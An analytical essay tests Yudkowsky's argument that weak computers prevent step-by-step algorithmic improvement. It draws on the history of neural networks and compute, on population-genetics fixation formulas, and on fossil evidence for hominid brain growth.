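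The break-even point therefore depends on a model's existing software as well as its size. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), training models to predict the results of their actions did little for Qwen2.5-7B on a difficult test but helped Qwen3-8B substantially. The models are almost the same size and differ mainly in that Qwen3-8B had better training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the same pattern on mathematics problems, where models that did better before reinforcement learning generally did better after it too. This fits Yudkowsky's mechanism, though good software can make up for a small machine.

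### Gains too small to measure and experiments too slow to run

Even a worthwhile improvement is of no use to a programmer who can't tell that it works. Suppose the programmer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a doubling has helped, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the model, each version of the program then needs about 130 attempts at the task at E₀, about 2,400 at E₀/100, and about 235,000 at E₀/10,000. If an attempt takes a minute, testing one version takes about two hours at E₀ and more than five months at E₀/10,000.

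Researchers have already had this problem with small language models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several methods that their developers had applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One team had reported gains of 10–15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other methods brought modest gains on the 2024 AIME that mostly disappeared on the 2025 one, and only one method was clearly better across the tests. Each year's AIME has just 30 questions, so a single run by a model that solves 30% of them has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which would hide a real gain of three points.

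A weak machine also limits how many ideas a researcher can try. The September 2026 experiment on data and recipes needed 49 training runs of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs each. A machine that performs 10^14 FLOPs per second finishes one run in about nine hours and all 49 in 18 days. At 10^9 FLOPs per second, one run takes a century. Most research ideas fail, so a programmer with the slower machine might never reach one that works. Smaller experiments would take less time, but their results can be misleading about larger networks, as Kaplan's advice on network size was.

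### The spider-sized brain

In his other footnote, Yudkowsky applies the argument to evolution. If hominids had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, each better algorithm would have run on less hardware and so brought a smaller advantage in reproduction. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a species and is half as likely to do so. If every step towards higher intelligence loses a factor of a thousand, he concludes that "this adaptation does not evolve at all", rather than evolving more slowly.

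The footnote relies on two standard approximations. In a population of N individuals, a mutation with selection coefficient s spreads to everyone with probability 2s, which takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations. Yudkowsky's example is an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, which gives a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and a time of 875 generations. Even a mutation this useful usually disappears, because its first few carriers may die young or pass on their other copy of the gene.

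These approximations break down when s is very small, because a mutation can also spread by luck. Biologists call such random changes in the frequency of genes drift. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gives a formula that covers both selection and drift:

U = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

U is the probability that a single new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. When 4Ns is large, the denominator is almost 1 and U is about 2s. As s approaches zero, U approaches 1 / (2N), because the population has 2N copies of the gene, two per individual, and without selection each is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies. The table gives the results for a population of 10,000.

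| Selection coefficient s | Chance of spreading | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 400 times |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 40 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.020% | 4.1 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.0061% | 1.2 times |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.0050% | 1 |
| −0.00001 (harmful) | 0.0041% | 0.8 times |

Cutting a mutation's 1% advantage a thousandfold lowers its chance of spreading only about 330-fold, because drift can also spread the mutation. The time it takes to spread rises about 22-fold, from about 1,800 generations to about 40,000. The longer time is based on *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), which gives about 4N generations for a mutation that spreads almost entirely by drift.

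So "does not evolve at all" is too strong if taken literally. As kr-colab's *Probabilities of fixation* explains, neutral mutations spread at the same rate in populations of every size, because a larger population produces more of them but each has a smaller chance of spreading. Brains would keep changing but would hardly improve. At s = 0.00001, a mutation that does as much harm as the helpful one does good spreads two-thirds as often. Mutations that damage a working organ are usually much more common than mutations that improve it, so damage would accumulate faster than improvements. But at s = 0.01, equally harmful mutations practically never spread.

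The break-even point for selection is an advantage of about s = 1 / (4N), or 0.0025% in a population of 10,000. A 1% advantage falls to that level after a 400-fold reduction, and a 10% advantage after a 4,000-fold reduction. Yudkowsky doesn't say how large the initial advantage is. If it started at 10%, a thousandfold reduction would still leave the mutation four times as likely to spread as a neutral one.

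### Population size and the supply of mutations

The N in these formulas is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same amount of drift. It is usually much smaller than the actual headcount. De Boer and colleagues put it at no more than 10,000 to 15,000 for early modern humans, with a drop to only hundreds for a period about 140,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* puts it at up to about 30,000 for the southern African population around 200,000 years ago.

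Drift may have affected earlier hominids less. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* fits a simple model in which the effective population was 100,000 until about a million years ago and 10,000 afterwards. With N at 100,000, a beneficial mutation with s = 0.00001 is four times as likely to spread as a neutral one, and 55 times as likely as an equally harmful one. The larger population would apply to most of the five million years that Yudkowsky discusses, so drift alone supports his conclusion less than the table for N = 10,000 implies.

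A mutation also has to occur before selection can act on it. Suppose that a particular mutation arises in one of every 100 million gene copies per generation, which is roughly the rate for a single letter of human DNA. A population of 10,000 then produces it about once in 5,000 generations, and most of those mutations disappear. With 25 years to a generation, the average wait for one that spreads is:

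| Effective population | s = 0.01 | s = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 million years | 2 billion years |
| 100,000 | 600,000 years | 600 million years |

The footnote's conclusion is therefore right in practice for any single mutation at both population sizes, since hominids had only five million years. If a thousand different mutations have the same benefit, the wait for one of them is a thousand times shorter. Many genes affect brain size, so it could still respond to weak selection in the larger population, but an algorithm that needs one particular change to the wiring could not.

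Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020), in *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, compared genes in 50 species from ten groups of animals to test how much the supply of mutations limits adaptation. Among primates, rodents and ants, whose populations have little genetic diversity, the more diverse species evolved useful changes to their proteins faster. This suggests that a shortage of useful mutations had slowed adaptation in these groups. Flies, mussels and butterflies showed almost no such relationship.

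The comparison between groups is more surprising, because primates and ants had somewhat higher rates of useful change than flies and mussels. Rousselle and colleagues suggest that small populations accumulate slightly harmful mutations, leaving more damage for later mutations to repair. If so, a high rate of adaptation in a small population may not mean the animals are getting better at anything.

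Direct evidence also shows that weak selection fails to keep complicated machinery working accurately. When a cell copies a gene, it cuts the copy and joins the right pieces, a process called splicing. Bénitière, Necsulea and Duret (2024), in *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy*, measured how often cells join the pieces in an unusual way in 53 species of insects and vertebrates. The average rate ranged from 0.8% in a fruit fly to 3.8% in a leafcutter bee, with humans at 3.4%. It tended to be higher in large and long-lived species, which usually have small effective populations. Most of the rare variants look like mistakes that do too little harm for selection to remove.

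The researchers had to infer population sizes from body length, lifespan and the pattern of changes in proteins, and these measures are only loosely correlated. But all three gave the same result, and it held for insects and vertebrates separately.

Increasing a population's size helps less and less, because many good mutations compete to spread at the same time. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculate that this competition allows at most about one useful mutation to spread per 200 generations in each centimorgan, a unit of length along a chromosome. Selection also becomes too weak to improve a trait that is already close to perfect, as with the program that already succeeds 98% of the time. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* describes a level of refinement above which drift prevents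 further progress. That level depends on the population's size and on how often mutations do harm.

### Why evolution can't plan ahead

In the investor's model, a planner could take a few unprofitable steps to reach the profitable ones that follow. Natural selection can't do this, because whether it spreads a mutation depends only on the mutation's present effects. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B until A has become common.

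Yudkowsky gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design on the far side of such a gap. It is highly efficient and occurs in a molecular machine that cells use to store energy, but evolution has produced it only a handful of times because half a wheel is no use to an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it, so a weak computer is less of a barrier to a programmer than a small brain is to a species, if the programmer has money and some reason to expect success.

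Evolution could in principle cross the gap in one jump. Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick have proposed that a single mutation gave humans the basic operation behind grammar. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation with a huge effect, if it occurred, would be much more likely to spread than one with a small effect. By their formula, a mutation that doubled the number of its carriers' offspring would spread about half the time. But such mutations are so rare that a moderate number of medium-sized steps is the more probable route. This result depends on an assumption about how quickly useful mutations become rarer as their benefit grows, and nobody can measure that for language.

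The first steps are even harder if an ability is useful only when others share it. A single individual with a mutation that helps it communicate has nobody to talk to. There is therefore a second break-even point, in the number of carriers, and the mutation has to become fairly common by luck before selection can favour it.

### Does scarcity make people more efficient?

One objection is that people with little hardware have the strongest reason to use it well, and DeepSeek is the usual example. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules. R1 still did slightly better on the 2024 AIME than a leading OpenAI model of the time. It did worse on one of two tests of practical programming (53.3% against 61.7%) and about as well on the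 other.

The objection is right in some cases, as the formula from the first footnote shows. A 1% saving in computation is worth 1% of what a developer spends on computing. Suppose that export controls triple the price of computing. If the developer then buys half as much, its spending rises by 50%, and so does the value of each efficiency improvement. If it buys 90% less, its spending falls by 70%, and improvements become less worthwhile. Scarcity therefore encourages developers to improve efficiency if they can still afford to buy a lot of computing.

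DeepSeek was in that position. Training the base model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, some 300 billion times the 10^13 at which the Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM disappears. By Yudkowsky's standard it was a large company paying high prices, and its computers were not weak. Its case doesn't show what export controls contributed either, because nobody knows how efficient the same engineers would have been with more chips. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, a method that worked well on a large network helped much less on a small one.

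### Small brains that do a lot

Spiders are an awkward example for the footnote, because evolution evidently kept improving algorithms even in very small brains. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, pluck the threads of a web to lure its owner, and take detours to reach their prey even when they lose sight of it on the way. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a human has nearly 100,000 times as many, yet a honeybee can learn to choose whichever of two patterns matches one it has just seen.

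Small animals often have larger populations and shorter generations than the hominids in the footnote. In an effective population of a million with one generation a year and the same mutation rate as before, a particular mutation with s = 0.00001 spreads after an average wait of 2.5 million years, compared with two billion for a hominid population of 10,000. Arthropods have existed for hundreds of millions of years, which is long enough for such a mutation to spread.

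Small animals can still have small effective populations. The leafcutter bee had the highest splicing rate of the 53 species that Bénitière and colleagues studied. *Genomic signatures of recent convergent transitions to social life in spiders* compared 22 spider species and found that selection against harmful mutations and for useful ones was weaker in those that live in groups, probably because they inbreed and only a small share of them reproduce.

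*Portia* and bees also solve narrow problems, for which a small brain may be enough hardware. In the model, E₀ is low for following a detour and may be much higher for grammar. These animals' abilities therefore don't show that a brain of that size could have improved step by step towards human intelligence.

They do cast doubt on the footnote's assumption that an algorithm's reproductive benefit shrinks in proportion to the hardware. Animals compete largely with members of their own species, whose brains are just as small. If a hominid with a spider-sized brain found slightly more food than its neighbours, it could have a 1% advantage over them, however badly they all performed by human standards. A chess programmer can make progress by playing one weak engine against another for the same reason.

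The assumption is more plausible for abilities that need a minimum amount of memory. An inherited talent for learning tens of thousands of words would be useless to an animal without enough memory to store them, just as Stockfish's network would be useless on a 486.

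## Neural network methods that waited for faster computers

If small improvements to algorithms aren't worth making on weak computers, the history of AI should include methods that researchers stopped improving and took up again once computers were faster. Neural networks look like the clearest case. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by 1989, largely abandoned them in the 1990s, and returned to them around 2012. But a field can also stall for lack of data, money or ideas, so the timing alone is weak evidence that slow computers were the cause.

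### The argument over raw power

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made much the same argument as Yudkowsky 37 years earlier. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that computers were about a million times too weak to match a human brain. He based this on vision. By his estimate, the human visual system performs about 1,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, on each million-point image, and it handles ten images a second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of

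10 × 1,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

He compared AI to flight. An inventor with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing to get off the ground, but almost anything flies with a strong engine, and the inventor can learn from flying a bad aeroplane. Similarly, AI researchers with weak machines had to look for efficient methods "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With more computing power, they could have run several crude methods, compared the results and improved the best one. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that the first algorithms can be too bad to be worth improving.

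*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned reply from the same month, found in a computer file labelled with the initials of John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful. The writer thought existing computers could reach it with good enough programs, but conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

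According to the reply, if Moravec had a brute-force solution to vision, he could have demonstrated it slowly on existing computers. By his own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer machine could do it in nine hours. He had already used several times that much computer time.

That is a good objection to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. It is a weaker objection to the need for computing power, because developing a vision program takes many images, and a machine fast enough to run the finished program can be far too slow to develop it. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, and at nine hours each, one pass through them would take about 1,200 years.

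McCarthy still held his view in 2007, when he wrote in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a program needed a lot of computation to match people, he took this as a sign that its designers didn't understand the task. Chess partly supports this, since Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer of the 1990s. But its programmers developed it on much faster computers. McCarthy may have been right that good programs for weak machines exist, even if Moravec was also right that people with only weak machines would struggle to find them.

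Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a typical AI program had only about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, even though computers became about 100,000 times more powerful over that period. Laboratories had bought cheaper machines and shared their budgets among more researchers. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for reading text and recognising speech began to work well.

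Programs that read print on 10-MIPS machines relied mostly on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples began to appear. Chess programs, meanwhile, had improved for decades because computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines. The comparison is useful but loose, because chess programmers also had a narrow task and a rating they could use to check whether a change had helped, which most AI researchers lacked.

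### The digit network of 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Such a network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters. The network learned by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts the parameter accordingly. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of about 2,000 test digits.

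The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a larger collection. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original. He then added later methods one at a time while keeping the network about the same size. The training times below are estimates for the 1989 workstation, scaled up by the number of times the network went through its training images.

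| Version | Digits misread | Time on the 1989 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 | 3 days |
| A newer measure of error | 87 | 3 days |
| AdamW added | 72 | 3 days |
| Slightly shifted copies of the images added | 43 | 8 days |
| Dropout and simpler units added | 32 | 10 days |
| 1989 method with 50,000 images | 54 | 3 months |

Dropout switches off units at random during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on a few of them. Together, the modern methods removed about 60% of the errors, and training with them would have taken only ten days in 1989. This counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, because the old workstation was strong enough to benefit from better software.

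The workstation was much too slow to find that software by trial and error, though. Twenty trials of the final version would take less than two hours on Karpathy's laptop but seven months on the workstation. Some changes also had effects too small to judge from one run. With 2,007 test digits, chance alone moves a count of 80 errors by about nine. The newer measure of error, which Karpathy kept, made the test result slightly worse at first, so a researcher in 1989 who tried it for three days might reasonably have gone back to the old one.

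After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions stabilise the training of much larger networks, so they don't help a four-layer network. A small Transformer with about the same number of parameters did worse than the convolutional network, which fits the finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

More data helped. Trained on 50,000 images with the modern methods, the network misread only 24 digits. But training on that much data also takes more computing power. Karpathy's run with the 1989 method went through 50,000 images 100 times, about 30 times as much training as LeCun's network had. He concluded that if he had gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

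An important limit of this case is that reading digits was much easier than recognizing photographs. The first network already read 95% of the digits correctly, so it was well above the break-even point for a weak computer.

### From digits to photographs

AlexNet was also a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, but it had 60 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its entry failed to include the right category in its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, according to the paper that introduced the network, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

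A rough calculation shows how far this was beyond the machines of 1989. LeCun's network performs about 64,000 multiplications per image, each followed by an addition, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as simply running the network. Over the whole training run that comes to about 6 × 10^10 FLOPs, so the workstation managed roughly 250,000 a second. AlexNet uses each of its parameters at least once per photograph, and it went through the photographs about 90 times. Its training therefore took at least

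60 million × 6 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4 × 10^16 FLOPs,

where the 6 stands for two operations, tripled for training. The workstation would have needed about 5,000 years. The true figure is higher, because a convolutional network uses many of its parameters repeatedly on each image.

In the years between, many researchers gave up on the method. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun remembers a "black period" when people mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them himself from 1996 to 2002. A later edition of the AlexNet paper says that a leading computer vision conference turned down a paper by LeCun's group because neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Many researchers had concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train. The AlexNet team thought this was a mistake, and that such networks had needed "far more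 labeled data and hugely more computation".

This case fits Yudkowsky's mechanism better than the digits example does. The method existed, but its early results on hard problems were poor, and most people blamed the method rather than the computers.

By 2012, researchers had larger datasets and better software as well as faster chips. Until a few years earlier, collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of pictures, too few to train a network of AlexNet's size. AlexNet used simpler units that made deep networks learn several times faster than the older kind, and the team wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Without dropout, the network memorised its training photographs and did much worse on new ones. The team also had to write an efficient program for running convolutions on GPUs.

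AlexNet therefore shows that faster hardware was necessary, but not that it would have been enough. The team did expect hardware to be the main limit from then on, and thought they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The 3 gigabytes of memory on each GPU restricted the network's size, so they split it across two. A version with half as many detectors in each convolutional layer, trained on one GPU, had a first-guess error rate 1.7 percentage points higher.

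### The right kind of chip

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the kind of hardware matters as well as the amount, because an idea can win by suiting the available machines and programming tools even if another idea is better. Ordinary processors (CPUs) became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, but they mostly carry out instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that a machine can do at the same time. GPUs are good at this because they were designed for video games, which need it too.

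Training a neural network can take far fewer processors with GPUs than with CPUs alone. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Engineers had tried to build parallel machines for AI in the 1980s, but designed most of them for programs that reason with logical rules, the leading approach at the time. A few companies made chips for neural networks but had too few customers to fund further development. Even in recent years, designing a new chip has cost $30–80 million and taken two to three years. Neural networks got suitable hardware only because millions of people bought GPUs to play games.

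Hooker makes a similar argument about programming languages. AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which suit logic but make neural networks awkward to write. LeCun's group still ran the 1989 network on a simulator written in Lisp. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced neural network research.

Whether a computer is weak or strong therefore depends on the algorithm. When Karpathy ran the 1989 network on an A100, an expensive GPU for data centres, it trained more slowly than on his laptop's CPU. The network was too small, and it learned from one image at a time, so most of the chip was idle. Unlike AlexNet, capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs, so researchers can't easily find out whether a large one would work well.

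Hooker admits that it is hard to know how well an idea would have worked on different hardware. Some ideas that did not catch on, possibly including capsule networks, may have been worse than the ones that did.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Programs that learn from success and failure are nearly as old as AI. In 1958 IBM had a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that adjusted its own rules for judging positions and later beat a Connecticut champion. Moravec notes that it ran on an IBM 704, a computer slower than 1 MIPS.

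Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became important only around 2024. By then, developers could start from large models that already solved some of the problems, so the training had successes to learn from. Forethought considers this use of reinforcement learning probably the largest single source of AI improvement over the last few years.

Weak hardware seems to have delayed this method too, but the evidence is indirect. Forethought gives several reasons to think this kind of training works very badly below a certain scale: small models rarely succeed, don't learn a wide enough range of behaviours, and stop improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's gain changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for this kind of training. This would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes last,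 after several other training stages that also affect the result.

A model's size and its earlier training both matter. Developers were waiting for models that could already reason a little, and they got them from better data and methods as well as more compute.

### What people discovered on weak machines

The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's second assertion is that researchers invented most of these methods on machines too weak to show what the methods could do. A new idea may therefore need only a good argument and a small demonstration. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963 and convolutional networks to 1982. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, but it came into wide use only after GPUs made large networks practical.

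These inventions show that some progress is possible even on weak computers. They don't directly contradict Yudkowsky's claim, because he was writing about step-by-step improvement. A researcher can invent backpropagation on paper, but tuning a network with many layers takes hundreds of training runs.

Ideas that nobody can use are also easily forgotten. By Hooker's account, researchers reinvented backpropagation in 1976 and again in 1988. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers had to rediscover several of his ideas about a century later.

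Powerful computers, by contrast, make some good ideas easy to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM on that year's computers, so its inventors would notice the improvement immediately.

Weak hardware therefore seems to have delayed refinement and adoption more than discovery. The evidence is biased toward this conclusion, because historians can list the ideas that people had too early but not the ideas that people missed because their computers were too weak.

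### How much computing power research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates more directly how much hardware researchers need to make a discovery. It lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100s, a type of advanced GPU. Nine needed hardly any FLOPs, because they produce the same results as earlier methods and only run faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model among many chips, required a large cluster.

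All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs on a single machine with eight GPUs. That is little compute by current standards, but LeCun's workstation would have needed five million years to run them. Eight H100s are about 30 billion times faster than that workstation, at their rated speed. Barnett's results show that a small laboratory today can still make important discoveries, but they provide little evidence about computers that are weak in Yudkowsky's sense.

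The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later checks that an innovation still helps in large models. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so some innovations may have been possible with less. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more researchers can make up for less compute. They describe research effort F with a formula that economists often use for combining two inputs:

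F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of human or machine thinking, and γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows the research effort that results from adding researchers while compute stays at 1 and γ at one half.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
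|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can at most double the effort, because they soon run out of compute for testing their ideas. If σ is 2, they can keep making progress by choosing and designing their experiments better. This is a modern form of the disagreement between Moravec and McCarthy.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They found a σ of 2.58, meaning researchers can replace compute quite easily. When they instead assumed that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, they got a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would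 mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

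Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence mixed. They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Barnett's figures suggest that they don't have to. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown five-fold. But those figures cover published first experiments, and small experiments can mislead, as the ones behind Kaplan's advice on network size did. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that further research could improve these predictions.

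## Hominid brain growth over five million years

Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is a single number, the four-fold growth of hominid brains. Fossil skulls are good enough to check that number, but they reveal much less about the wiring, which he credited with most of the gain. Nobody can put new wiring into an old brain to measure its effect, the way hippke ran a new chess engine at the speed of an old computer.

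### Brain volumes

Brains don't fossilise, but the space inside a skull has almost the same volume as the brain it held. Most of the averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The range for *Homo naledi* comes from *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026).

| Species | Lived (years ago) | Brain volume (ml) | Skulls |
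|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
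| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before about 10,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–241,000 | 465–610 | 3 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 | 426 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | |

These figures are approximate. Three of the species have only one measurable skull, and two methods of measuring the same skull from Ngawi in Java gave 870 ml and 959 ml.

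The factor of four is still about right. No measured skull dates from five million years ago, but *Ardipithecus* lived not much later, and the average human brain today is 3.8 to 4.4 times as large as its brain. Tattersall and colleagues also find four-fold growth, though over seven million years, by comparing the earliest hominids with Ice Age people. Yudkowsky's further claim that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains is a little too high, since the ratio is 3.3 by these figures.

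Bigger bodies account for some of the growth. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain size at first closely tracked body weight and became more independent of it only in the last 500,000 years.

A four-fold increase in brain size over five million years averages one doubling every 2.5 million years, but the growth was not steady. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. A straight line through the series gives a doubling every 1.7 million years, but the skulls fall into four phases. Brains changed little until two million years ago, grew for half a million years, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until near the end of the Ice Age. The two growth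 phases together lasted about 1.2 million years, so brains doubled roughly every 600,000 to 700,000 years while they were growing.

### Whether selection favoured larger brains

Yudkowsky's argument depends on natural selection keeping brain size near whatever value was best at the time. If brains grew by chance, we cannot infer from their size how useful a larger brain was.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for selection in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analysed 285 skulls and repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body weights, species labels and family trees. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. The researchers point out that feedback between brain size and culture, language or social life would produce such acceleration.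 Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had also found accelerating growth towards larger brains, although a model with acceleration and no preferred direction fitted their data almost as well.

Tattersall and colleagues think instead that most increases came with the arrival of new species, and that brains often stayed the same size within a species for a long time. The disagreement is partly about which skulls belong to which species, but Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got the same result. Both groups reject a single steady trend. Tattersall and colleagues also point out that brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and Asia, which suggests a common cause rather than luck.

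In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) found little support for steady selection. They compared the shape and size of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution. Random change and stability fitted the braincase best. However, each of their two lineages had only five or six steps, and their scoring method penalises complicated models. Without the penalty, steady selection would have fitted the main changes in shape better than the simpler models did. Leaving out the two oldest skulls also changed which models fitted the Neanderthal lineage best. Hubbe and Harvati accept that selection could have acted in short bursts that their data can't show.

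Gingerich's figures allow a rough check on the role of chance. He estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, in either direction. If each of the 127,600 generations in his series had taken a step of that size in a random direction, the typical total change would have been

0.15 × √127,600 ≈ 54 standard deviations.

The actual change was about 13, much less than chance alone would have produced. This is what one would expect if selection kept brain size near a slowly rising best value. Differences between individual skulls and errors in measuring them probably make the estimated step too large, so the result only weakly supports Yudkowsky's assumption.

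### Small brains with newer abilities

A few hominids come close to a swap test, because they seem to have had newer abilities in brains the size of earlier hominids'.

Hominids were making the first stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, when their brains averaged around 450 ml, about a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. Tattersall and colleagues consider this kind of toolmaking beyond the ability of any living ape. They find no growth in the toolmakers' brains at the time or soon after, so this advance needed almost no new hardware.

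*Homo naledi* is a more dramatic and more disputed case. It lived in southern Africa at about the time *Homo sapiens* appeared and had a brain the size of a gorilla's. Cofran and colleagues digitally reconstructed the inside of its most complete skull and compared it with 13 other fossils. The brain's overall shape was closest to that of *Homo erectus* from Indonesia, which had a brain 30–80% larger. A region at the front that people use for speech and toolmaking was enlarged and folded much as it is in humans. This suggests that the brain's organisation could change while its size stayed the same.

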